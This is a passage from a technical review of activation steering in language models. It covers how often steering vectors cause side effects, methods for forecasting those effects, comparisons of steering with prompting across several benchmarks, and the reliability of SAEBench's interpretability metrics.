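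A benchmark score can stay the same even when many answers change. When Cho and colleagues tried to improve Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy, fine-tuning corrected 1,616 wrong answers but made 1,108 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 508. One version of their SAE method corrected 697 and made 182 wrong, for a net gain of 515. The net gains were nearly equal, but fine-tuning introduced about six times as many errors.

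### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Estimating how common side effects are requires measuring many behaviours, including ones nobody expects to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a fixed set of 67 behaviours, from giving examples to refusing risky requests. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with a DiffMean vector for each behaviour, built from about 50 pairs of prompts. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The analysis used only these vectors but covered their effects on all 67 behaviours.

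A side effect can only show up on prompts where the affected behavior is relevant. For example, a model is unlikely to show empathy when asked to fix a sorting function. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline harmful requests.

For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed intact. They picked five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four replies to each prompt at each strength, or 20 per prompt. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then graded every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 replies and more than eight million grades per model.

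For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the grades for one behaviour as the strength of one vector varied. Its slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is the grade of a reply, α is the strength that produced it, and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average grades for "gives examples" are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5. The slope is 1.8/10, or 0.18 points per unit of strength. The average slope over all prompts fills one cell of a table that Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, here 4, gives a total change of 0.72 points.

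Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 cells in which one behaviour's vector might affect another behaviour. To limit false alarms across so many tests, Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the cells by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. It then finds the largest rank k for which

p ≤ 0.05 × k / 3,432

and accepts the first k cells. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted cells to about 5%. For Gemma-3-4B it accepted 1,124, of which around 56 or fewer should be false.

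Steering in a random direction, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, changed the grades by only about 0.007 points. This suggests that disturbing the model is not enough to produce the measured effects, but the check covered only six cells and one random seed. Vectors built from shuffled labels would have been a stricter control. Rebuilding the matrices from two separate halves of the prompts gave more convincing evidence. The effects ranked similarly in both halves, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86, and the 100 largest almost always had the same direction in both.

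### Many side effects, few patterns

The next table shows how common the side effects were. Sizes are total changes in the judge's grade over a vector's usable range.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tested pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
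| Significant effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative, which makes the model volunteer suggestions, affected 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent affected nine. The rates also depend on how strongly the models were steered. The maximum strengths for Qwen were between 0.3 and 0.8 times a typical activation norm, compared with at most 0.1 times for either Gemma model.

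Most of the variation in each matrix follows one pattern, in which each vector has a number a, each behaviour has a number b, and the effect of the vector on the behaviour is a × b. The best-fitting pattern of this kind explained about 64% of the variance in all three models. It mainly separates elaborate replies from terse ones. Vectors at one end made the models offer more suggestions, examples and background explanation, while those at the other end made replies shorter and punchier.

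The judge does not seem to have created this pattern by grading the behaviours as if they were nearly the same. In its grades of unsteered replies, the strongest pattern explained only about 10% of the variance. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

But this pattern means the number of side effects overstates how many separate things go wrong. A vector that makes replies more elaborate may count as ten side effects when a user would notice one. Some of these changes also follow from the target behaviour. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered the grade for giving examples by 0.92 points, one of the largest effects on that model, but a minimal answer has little room for examples.

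Ong and colleagues checked part of this problem and found that pairs of behaviours that rarely occur together in ordinary replies were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. They didn't check behaviours that naturally go together, such as thoroughness and giving examples. If changes that follow from the target don't count, the true rates are probably below the 33% to 50% in the table, but they are unlikely to be close to zero because about half of the significant effects lay mostly outside the dominant pattern.

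*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found a shared pattern, this time in a larger model. It built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, and all five mainly made the model act more autonomously. The persistence vector raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of persistence by only 0.52. The vectors still produced different behavior, with the autonomy vector leading the model to run code and the tool-use vector leading it to search the web compulsively.

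Side effects also appear more common for some models and traits than for others. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that steering a medical model's reports caused more unintended changes than intended ones, although about 35% of cases showed no change. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

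### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found no evidence that developers can predict side effects on refusals by comparing vectors before steering, a check that takes little compute. Across the vectors in each model, those with a higher cosine similarity to the refusal vector did not tend to increase refusals more. The correlations were slightly negative, and their margins of error ruled out a moderate positive relationship. A similarity near 0 is therefore not good evidence that a vector will leave refusals unchanged.

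Part of the problem is that the side effects between two behaviours can have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering towards each behaviour significantly affected the other, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs, depending on the model. Almost all of these pairs held up when Ong and colleagues retested them, requiring both effects to be significant in the observed direction.

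When steering behaviour A increases behaviour B but steering B decreases A, no symmetric measure (one that ignores which behaviour is being steered) can predict both effects correctly. The cosine similarity of A and B, for example, is the same whichever one is steered, so it gives the same prediction for both effects.

This limit explains only part of the failure. Even if 26% of these pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could get 87% of the signs right, because it could get both signs right in the other 74% of pairs and one of the two in each opposite pair. But ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and only about 1% on Gemma-3-12B. The best of several refined versions explained 23%.

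A more basic problem is that cosine similarity compares vectors at the layer where they enter the model, but the reply depends on what later layers do with them. Two vectors can be at right angles at that layer and still affect the same behaviour a few layers later.

High similarity can still be a sign that a vector is poorly separated from its neighbours, although low similarity does not show that steering is safe. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built two vectors for each emotion in a speech model, using a separate group of speakers for each. The two "angry" vectors had a similarity of 0.65 with each other, but "angry" also had a similarity of 0.60 with "surprise". The two "sad" vectors were much closer to each other than to any other emotion. Steering tended to produce the intended emotion when there was a clear gap like this, but not when there wasn't.

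### Forecasting from unsteered replies

The method that Ong and colleagues propose treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It has three steps, none of which requires steering:

1. **Collect ordinary replies.** The team recorded activations from between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model, both at the layer they planned to steer and at one four or five layers later. The judge graded each reply for all 67 behaviours.
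2. **Train a probe for each behaviour.** The probe r is a direction in the later layer that predicts the judge's grade.
3. **Learn how activations change between the layers.** A matrix W predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

The forecast for the effect of steering vector v on the behaviour with probe r is then

forecast = (Wv) · r

Wv estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product measures how far that moves the model along the probe's direction. A positive result predicts more of the behaviour, and a negative one predicts less.

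An invented two-dimensional example shows how this method can predict side effects with opposite signs. Let the vectors for behaviours A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Suppose W turns any (x, y) into (x, x + y), and the probes are (2, −1) for A and (0, 1) for B. Vector A becomes (1, 1), and its dot product with B's probe is 1, so steering A should increase B. Vector B stays at (0, 1), and its dot product with A's probe is −1, so steering B should reduce A.

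To test the method, Ong and colleagues forecast each vector's effects without using any measurements of that vector's effects. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement averaged 0.35 to 0.39 in the three models, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect method to between 0.83 and 0.91. These figures cover only the behaviours whose probes worked well on ordinary replies. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlations were between 0.22 and 0.30.

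The probes seem to be the weakest part. Even when the team steered the models and applied the probes to the resulting activations, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45, so better estimates of how a vector travels through the layers would not help much.

### What the 68% to 78% accuracy covers

The paper's main claim is that the method correctly predicts the direction of 68% to 78% of major side effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. "Major" here means the 10% of effects that the method predicted would be largest. This group includes only about 20% of the effects that were in the largest 10% when measured, though the method predicts the direction correctly for at least 90% of those it includes.

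Cosine similarity forecast the direction of the effects it flagged almost as well as the new method did, scoring 66%, 75% and 67% in the three models compared with 68%, 78% and 71%. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. However, the new method is better at ranking a vector's effects, and it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector.

The size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which steering vector is used, because some behaviours change easily whatever the vector. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them identified large effects more reliably than the forecast did. Of the five behaviours this method ranked highest for a vector, 42% to 54% were among those the vector changed most, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast.

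A developer with a new vector could therefore start by testing the behaviours that usually change, and use the forecast to decide whether to look for an increase or a decrease. But someone must first have steered the same model with other vectors to learn which behaviours those are. Neither method finds enough of the large effects to replace testing the steered model.

### How far these results reach

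The 67 behaviours mostly cover how a model responds, and none directly measures knowledge or arithmetic, so losses like those Sprejer and colleagues found would not appear in the matrix unless they changed the grade for one of the 67 behaviours. The prompts also include no deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, steering weakened safety most against such attempts, so a vector with no significant effect on refusal in the matrix could still make a model less safe.

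A language model gave all the grades. A second judge, from another company's model family, largely agreed with the first, and their rank correlation was 0.93 on the replies both graded. Agreement with people is much less certain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's grades, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The researcher's and judge's rankings met the team's standard for agreement on only four behaviours. Agreement was nearly perfect for empathy and detecting harmful intent, but the lowest correlation was 0.30.

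The models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results for the 35-billion-parameter agent suggest that shared side effects don't disappear with size, but nobody has shown that the forecasting method works on larger models.

It is also unclear how well results for DiffMean vectors apply to SAE features. A DiffMean vector captures every difference between its two sets of examples, so it might have more side effects than a single feature. *Look Before You Steer* found that features with many close neighbours are easier to steer, but it leaves open whether they also have more side effects.

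*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this and other possible warning signs on 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at a strength of 1 and counted how many features of an SAE at a later layer changed noticeably. Statistics computed beforehand predicted this count fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the best single predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. In GPT-2, the best predictor was the number and closeness of a feature's neighbours, while in Llama it was how strongly the feature directly affected the scores of possible next words.

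Choosing features by these predictions helped more in Llama than in Gemma. On new text in Llama, features predicted to be clean changed 26% fewer other features than those predicted to be messy, relative to the size of their effect on the output. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%. These changes are internal to the model, and some may never affect the text. A strength of 1 is also very small for Gemma-2-2B, judging by the norms that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, where the reduction was already smaller at a strength of 2.

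## Which methods do best once side effects are counted?

Prompting is still the best method overall. Some steering methods now produce a stronger target effect than prompting, but in the broadest comparison so far, all of those methods also caused more side effects. Steering clearly beat prompting at one task, making a model reply in a chosen language.

### What later benchmarks add to AxBench

AxBench grades whether a steered reply contains the concept, stays on topic and reads fluently. Several later benchmarks measure things it leaves out. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025; originally named SteeringControl) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering still works when the prompt changes but the steering strength stays the same. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*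 (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, which varies how specific the steering target is. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for steering models to answer in any of 32 languages.

| Benchmark | Models | Methods | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteeringSafety, by Siu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Five steering methods | Change in the target behaviour and in all the others, across 17 datasets |
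| FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues | Six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters | CAA, ITI and two methods based on PCA | Pass or fail on control, general ability and robustness |
| SteerEval, by Xu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting, PCA, DiffMean, RePS | Concept, relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 4 |
| CLaS-Bench, by Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B | Two prompts and six steering methods | Share of replies in the right language, and their relevance |

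### Steering methods compared with each other

SteeringSafety and FaithSteer-BENCH compare steering methods only with each other and with the unsteered model, so they can show which methods cause less damage but not whether prompting would cause even less.

Siu and colleagues steer models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then measure the other behaviours in the benchmark, which range from flattery and political leaning to expert-level reasoning. Their October 2025 version covers seven areas, and the version published at ICML 2026 covers nine. They call unintended change "entanglement" and compute it as

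entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where n is the number of datasets outside the target area. If steering raises one score by 6 points, lowers another by 6 and leaves two alone, entanglement is √(72/4), or about 4.2. Squaring keeps gains from cancelling losses, but it also counts an improvement as heavily as a loss of the same size.

The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattery or needlessly prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a benchmark that tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. Some effects were hard to anticipate. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

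The two methods that Siu and colleagues call DIM and ACE were generally the most effective for harmful requests and bias. Both remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one. DIM and CAA both find their direction by difference in means, but when the target was answering harmful requests, DIM's ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was 6.50 on Llama and 4.48 on Qwen, while CAA's was 0.87 and 0.16. How a method applies a direction may therefore matter as much as how it finds one. DIM and CAA also differ in the format of their examples and in the layers and tokens they change, so removal may not fully explain the gap.

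The ratio is a weak way to rank methods because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A method that improves the target by 3 points with an entanglement of 0.3 gets a ratio of 10. One that improves it by 40 points with an entanglement of 8 gets only 5, although most users would probably find that method more useful. This matters for the bias results, where the highest ratio was 8.70 but no improvement reached 20%.

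Ding and colleagues choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data, then apply three pass-or-fail tests. The method must produce enough of the target behaviour, preserve general abilities, and keep its effect when the prompt changes. These changes include giving the model a role, rewording the template, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and symbols.

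For refusal, all three results are reported for CAA and ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed the test of control. Both methods raised the average probability of the wanted answer on every model, but the test also requires a minimum level of control and enough stability. CAA preserved general ability on all four models, while ITI did so on none. However, the strength was chosen to give the most control, regardless of general ability, so ITI might have preserved general ability at a lower strength.

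The robustness results are less informative than they look. Robustness is the probability of the wanted answer under the most damaging prompt change, divided by its probability with the original prompt. On refusal, the most damaging change was always Base64, and the probability was then between 0.46 and 0.51 for every model and method in the main comparison, about what a model would get by guessing between two answers. The ratio on refusal therefore depends mostly on how well steering worked before the change.

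Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed, with a ratio of 0.48/0.58, or 0.83, and it had the lowest starting probability of the eight combinations. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA worked better on ordinary prompts but failed the test, with a ratio of 0.51/0.77, or 0.66. The test thus favours weak steering, and failing it may only show that the model cannot read Base64. Reporting the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions would show whether it can.

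### Where steering matches or beats prompting

SteerEval, by Xu and colleagues, tests steering at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest level might require the model to express autonomy, the middle level to do so by presenting decisions as its own, and the most detailed level to use the word "self-authored". The benchmark has 72 concepts, with eight at each level in each of three areas (personality, sentiment and features of language). GPT-4.1 mini grades each reply for concept, relevance and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three grades gives a score from 0 to 4. The table shows averages over the three areas on Gemma-2-9B.

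| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |

RePS and even plain DiffMean did as well as prompting on broad aims. RePS also matched a plain prompt on these aims in Qwen and Llama, but a prompt with three examples did better than both there. When the task required exact wording, DiffMean almost always failed and RePS scored well below prompting. This is probably because a prompt can name the required word, while a difference in means represents everything that distinguishes two sets of texts.

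Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench, whose concepts are often quite specific. That is plausible, but many AxBench labels name a topic rather than an exact word, so they are probably closer to SteerEval's middle level, where the gap is smaller. SteerEval also has only eight concepts in each category and five validation questions per concept for choosing a steering strength, so differences of one or two tenths of a point mean little. It also doesn't test whether steering causes lost knowledge or weaker safety.

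CLaS-Bench gives the strongest result in favour of steering. Gurgurov and colleagues use 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steer the model to answer in a particular language. They use an automatic classifier to check the language of the reply and an LLM judge to grade its relevance. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the two results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, DiffMean averaged 84.5. A method that changes the activations of individual language-specific neurons came second, with 80.1. An English instruction such as "Respond in German" averaged 67.7, and the same instruction in the target language averaged 67.3. DiffMean vectors computed from SAE features scored 42.3, so the SAE again made steering worse.

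DiffMean beat both prompts in 26 languages but lost to at least one of them in Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. In Maltese, it scored 15.6, while the English instruction scored 68.7. Most of these six languages have relatively little text online, so the model may represent them less clearly.

Language is probably an unusually good target for DiffMean because it affects nearly every word of a reply and labelled examples are plentiful. The team could use ten million tokens per language, whereas the AxBench vectors came from 144 short texts per concept.

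The prompting baseline in CLaS-Bench was also weak. When the target was English, prompting scored only 7.1, which means about 4% of the replies were in English. One question in 32 was already in English, so the instruction had almost no effect. A clearer prompt might have worked better, and CLaS-Bench chose the best layer and strength for each steering method but did no similar search for prompts. But leaving out English only reduces DiffMean's average lead over the better prompt from about 17 points to 14.

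### Eleven side effects in one average

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* presents SteerScope, which counts more kinds of side effects than any of these benchmarks. It tests 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its concepts come from AxBench, and its main prompting baseline uses an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 writes for each concept.

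SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the target effect, which is AxBench's grade for the concept, from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- **Language:** fluency.
- **Ability:** relevance to the instruction, MMLU, mathematics problems, a language-understanding test called SuperGLUE, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.
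- **Safety and reliability:** the share of harmful requests answered, the share of harmless requests refused, two bias scores from BBQ, and a test of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA.

The SteerScope team combines the eleven as

side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

after reversing the measures on which a lower score is better. Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale from 0 to 2 and changes nothing else. Relevance has fallen by 0.2 of its range, so the average side effect is 0.2/11, or about 0.02. An average of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by a tenth of their ranges on average.

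For methods with an adjustable strength, the team plotted this average against the target effect at up to 14 strengths. Side effects generally grew with the target effect. Methods that train an intervention usually had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction without training, such as DiffMean.

### No steering method beat prompting on both counts

On both models, every activation steering method that produced a stronger target effect than prompting also had a larger average side effect. The most successful was A-PSR, which applies Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitation method at every layer. It raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with an average side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with an average side effect of 0.11.

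A-PSR has a stronger target effect than prompting but also more side effects, so this result doesn't show that prompting is better for every purpose. The choice depends on how much damage a user will accept for a stronger effect.

Prompts also differ in their trade-offs. SteerScope includes a fixed instruction to mention the concept even if the answer makes no sense. The next table compares this instruction with the DeepSeek-written prompt and A-PSR on English questions for 50 concepts with the 9B model. Concept, relevance and fluency scores each range from 0 to 2.

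| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A-PSR had nearly the same target effect as the fixed written prompt and lost less than half as much relevance. Its combined AxBench-style score rose by 1.18 over the unsteered model, compared with 1.03 for the prompt. A benchmark that used only this combined score would have ranked A-PSR first.

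But relevance and fluency are only two of the eleven side effects. An average side effect of 0.12 implies that the other nine worsened by about 0.13 of their ranges on average. This estimate is rough because the average and the table come from different samples of concepts, but it suggests that AxBench misses a good deal of the damage A-PSR causes.

Users can adjust the strength of steering continuously. They can also word a prompt more gently or insistently, but this changes the effect much less predictably. High steering strengths can also produce target effects that the written prompt did not reach. No method did better than prompting on the average side effect, but some had a better trade-off on individual ability measures.

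Weak steering sometimes even improved scores on unrelated tests. On the 2B model, weak steering with some methods raised MMLU accuracy, but steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance to the model could raise accuracy, both directions should have done so. Some of the concepts are therefore probably linked to the abilities that MMLU tests.

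### How the weights can change a ranking

Giving all eleven measures equal weight implies that a loss of fluency matters as much as an equally large rise in answers to harmful requests. Someone running a public chatbot might consider the harmful answers worse. In the following invented example, method A mainly damages language and ability, and method B mainly damages safety and reliability.

| | Method A | Method B |
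|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the six language and ability measures | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Loss on each of the five safety and reliability measures | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| Average with safety measures counted three times | 0.057 | 0.097 |

Method B ranks above method A with equal weights, but below it when safety counts three times as much. Neither ranking is wrong, because the weights reflect different priorities.

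The average can also hide damage when an improvement offsets it. Suppose steering raises a model's refusal rate by 30 percentage points on both harmful and harmless requests. The extra refusals count as a gain of 0.3 on harmful requests and a loss of 0.3 on harmless ones, so the average doesn't change even though the model has become much less useful. Siu and colleagues avoid this by squaring the changes, but then real improvements count as side effects. Reporting gains and losses separately would avoid both problems.

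Dividing by the range doesn't make the measures fully comparable either. Fluency can fall from nearly 2 to 0, almost its whole range, but a model that starts at 60% on MMLU's four-option questions can lose only about 35 points before it is guessing. Complete loss of knowledge would therefore count for less than complete loss of fluency.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* checks whether equal weighting explains its main result. The team drew a million sets of random weights in each of three ways and recalculated the average side effect for each set. The table shows how often no method, at any tested strength, had both a stronger target effect and fewer side effects than prompting.

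| How the weights were chosen | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All combinations equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The weights therefore have little effect on the result for prompting unless a user cares about only a few measures. Even then, another method beats prompting on both counts only about 10% of the time.

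The check does not show that the ranking of the steering methods is equally stable. Two methods that both do worse than prompting could still switch places, like the two in the invented example. At the strengths with the best AxBench-style scores, different side-effect measures often ranked the methods differently, especially on the 2B model. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests had little in common with most of the others, and sometimes tended toward the opposite order.

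Reweighting also can't account for side effects that SteerScope leaves out. SteerScope appears to use harmful requests without adversarial rewording, but Goyal and Daumé found that steering weakened safety most when requests were adversarially reworded. If some methods are more vulnerable to reworded requests than others, their ranking could change again.

### Other languages and fewer examples

SteerScope also tested whether steering with English training data works on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It divided the average improvement in the AxBench-style score across these four languages by the improvement in English. A ratio of 1 means that steering helped as much, on average, in the other languages as in English.

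| Method | 2B: gain in English | 2B: share retained | 9B: gain in English | 9B: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

On the 2B model, prompting kept its full effect in languages other than English, while DiffMean kept less than half of an already small gain. DiffMean raised the concept grade by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With FLAS, by contrast, the gain in the concept grade itself fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

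The gap between prompting and DiffMean mostly closed on the 9B model, and A-PSR retained about as much as prompting. But the ratio can make weak methods look better than they are. A linear probe had the highest ratio on the 9B model, 1.23, but its gain in English was only 0.21.

The English results also show how much published scores depend on the set-up. FLAS and HyperSteer had matched or exceeded prompting in earlier AxBench comparisons, but both scored below it here. The earlier scores are not necessarily wrong, because SteerScope uses new training texts written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and its language test covers only 50 concepts.

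The team acknowledges that the English gains may be slightly too high, because it chose each method's strength on the English evaluation set. In the language test, this bias would make steering look worse than it is, because an inflated English gain lowers the retained share. The bias doesn't affect the trade-off curves, which show every strength.

A-PSR's lead over prompting on the AxBench-style score depends on having enough training data. With the full training set of 144 examples per concept, A-PSR was ahead on both the 9B and 2B models. When the team instead trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept, A-PSR fell behind on both. Its average gain was 0.91 on the 9B model, compared with 1.06 for prompting, and 0.63 on the 2B model, compared with 0.79. The two tests used different decoding settings, but prompting's gains changed little between them.

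Results also depended on which training examples a method received. For a typical concept on the 2B model, A-PSR's gain had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the five training sets. Prompting had no such variation because it uses no training examples.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that DiffMean and HyperSteer keep a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples. HyperSteer trains one network on many concepts together, which probably helps. For DiffMean, the finding comes from the 9B model; on the 2B model, its average gain with 24 examples was only 0.03, compared with 0.22 in the language test with the full training data. Each method ran at the strength that was best with all the data, so a different strength might have given better results with fewer examples.

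### How far results on small models reach

SteerScope's results come from two sizes of Gemma 2. The other benchmarks add models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families, but no model in these five benchmarks has more than 13 billion parameters or was released after 2024.

Some evidence comes from larger or newer models, but it covers fewer side effects. Prompting still outperformed the RePS vector on AxBench's test with Gemma-3-27B, and Auto Steer reduced accuracy less in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 8B model.

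It is hard to predict how the comparison would change for larger models. They usually follow written instructions better, which should help prompting. But DiffMean, RePS and HyperSteer also had larger gains and transferred better between languages on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B.

Those improvements may not be due to model size alone. SteerScope applied single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Steering in the larger model therefore left many more layers to process the change. Testing each model at several depths would help separate the effect of size from the effect of the layer.

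## Can interpretability methods be tested against known answers?

Researchers can test interpretability methods against known answers in networks and data built for the purpose, but success there doesn't guarantee success on a trained language model. On trained models they must rely on indirect measures, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random weights do nearly as well as fully trained ones on some of these.

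### Why there is no answer key

Researchers have no correct list of a model's features to check an SAE against. Such a list may not exist, because a model might not represent every concept as a single direction.

The problem remains in much smaller networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attempts to explain networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. Researchers published one explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023 and a different one in 2024, and a broader analysis in 2025 found both incomplete.

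Some benchmarks measure properties that a good set of features should have. Others use networks or data that researchers have designed. A benchmark can also test a hypothesis about what one part of a trained model does by checking whether changing that part has the predicted effect.

### SAEBench measures what good features should do

The most widely used collection of indirect measures comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. It has eight metrics in four groups.

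| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's label which texts activate it |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept from one or a few features |
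| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender |
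| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one attribute of an entity and no others |

Absorption is a side effect of the training objective. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate SAE would activate both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature on the word "pig". But training penalises active features, and the SAE gets a lower penalty if the "pig" feature represents both concepts and the "mammal" feature stays inactive. Suppressing the "mammal" feature would then have no effect on the word "pig".

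Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They found that an SAE's balance of reconstruction and sparsity, which most earlier work had tried to improve, does not reliably predict its other scores. In the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time without explaining anything.

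The clearest example in their results is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and detailed features together by training nested dictionaries. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed activations less well than the TopK designs but did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and labels in every design, while absorption got worse and SCR fell in most designs other than Matryoshka.

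These tasks are only partly practical. Unlearning is the closest to something a developer might want, but Gemma-2-2B had enough of the relevant knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning test sets. SCR and TPP measure the accuracy of small classifiers that use the SAE's output, so they don't show whether the language model itself behaves differently. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

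### Two of the metrics fail basic checks

One of SAEBench's own developers later audited six of its metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is unlikely to be chance. For TPP with 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and this threshold was 0.083, so one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, had a threshold of only 0.004 when the classifier used a single feature.

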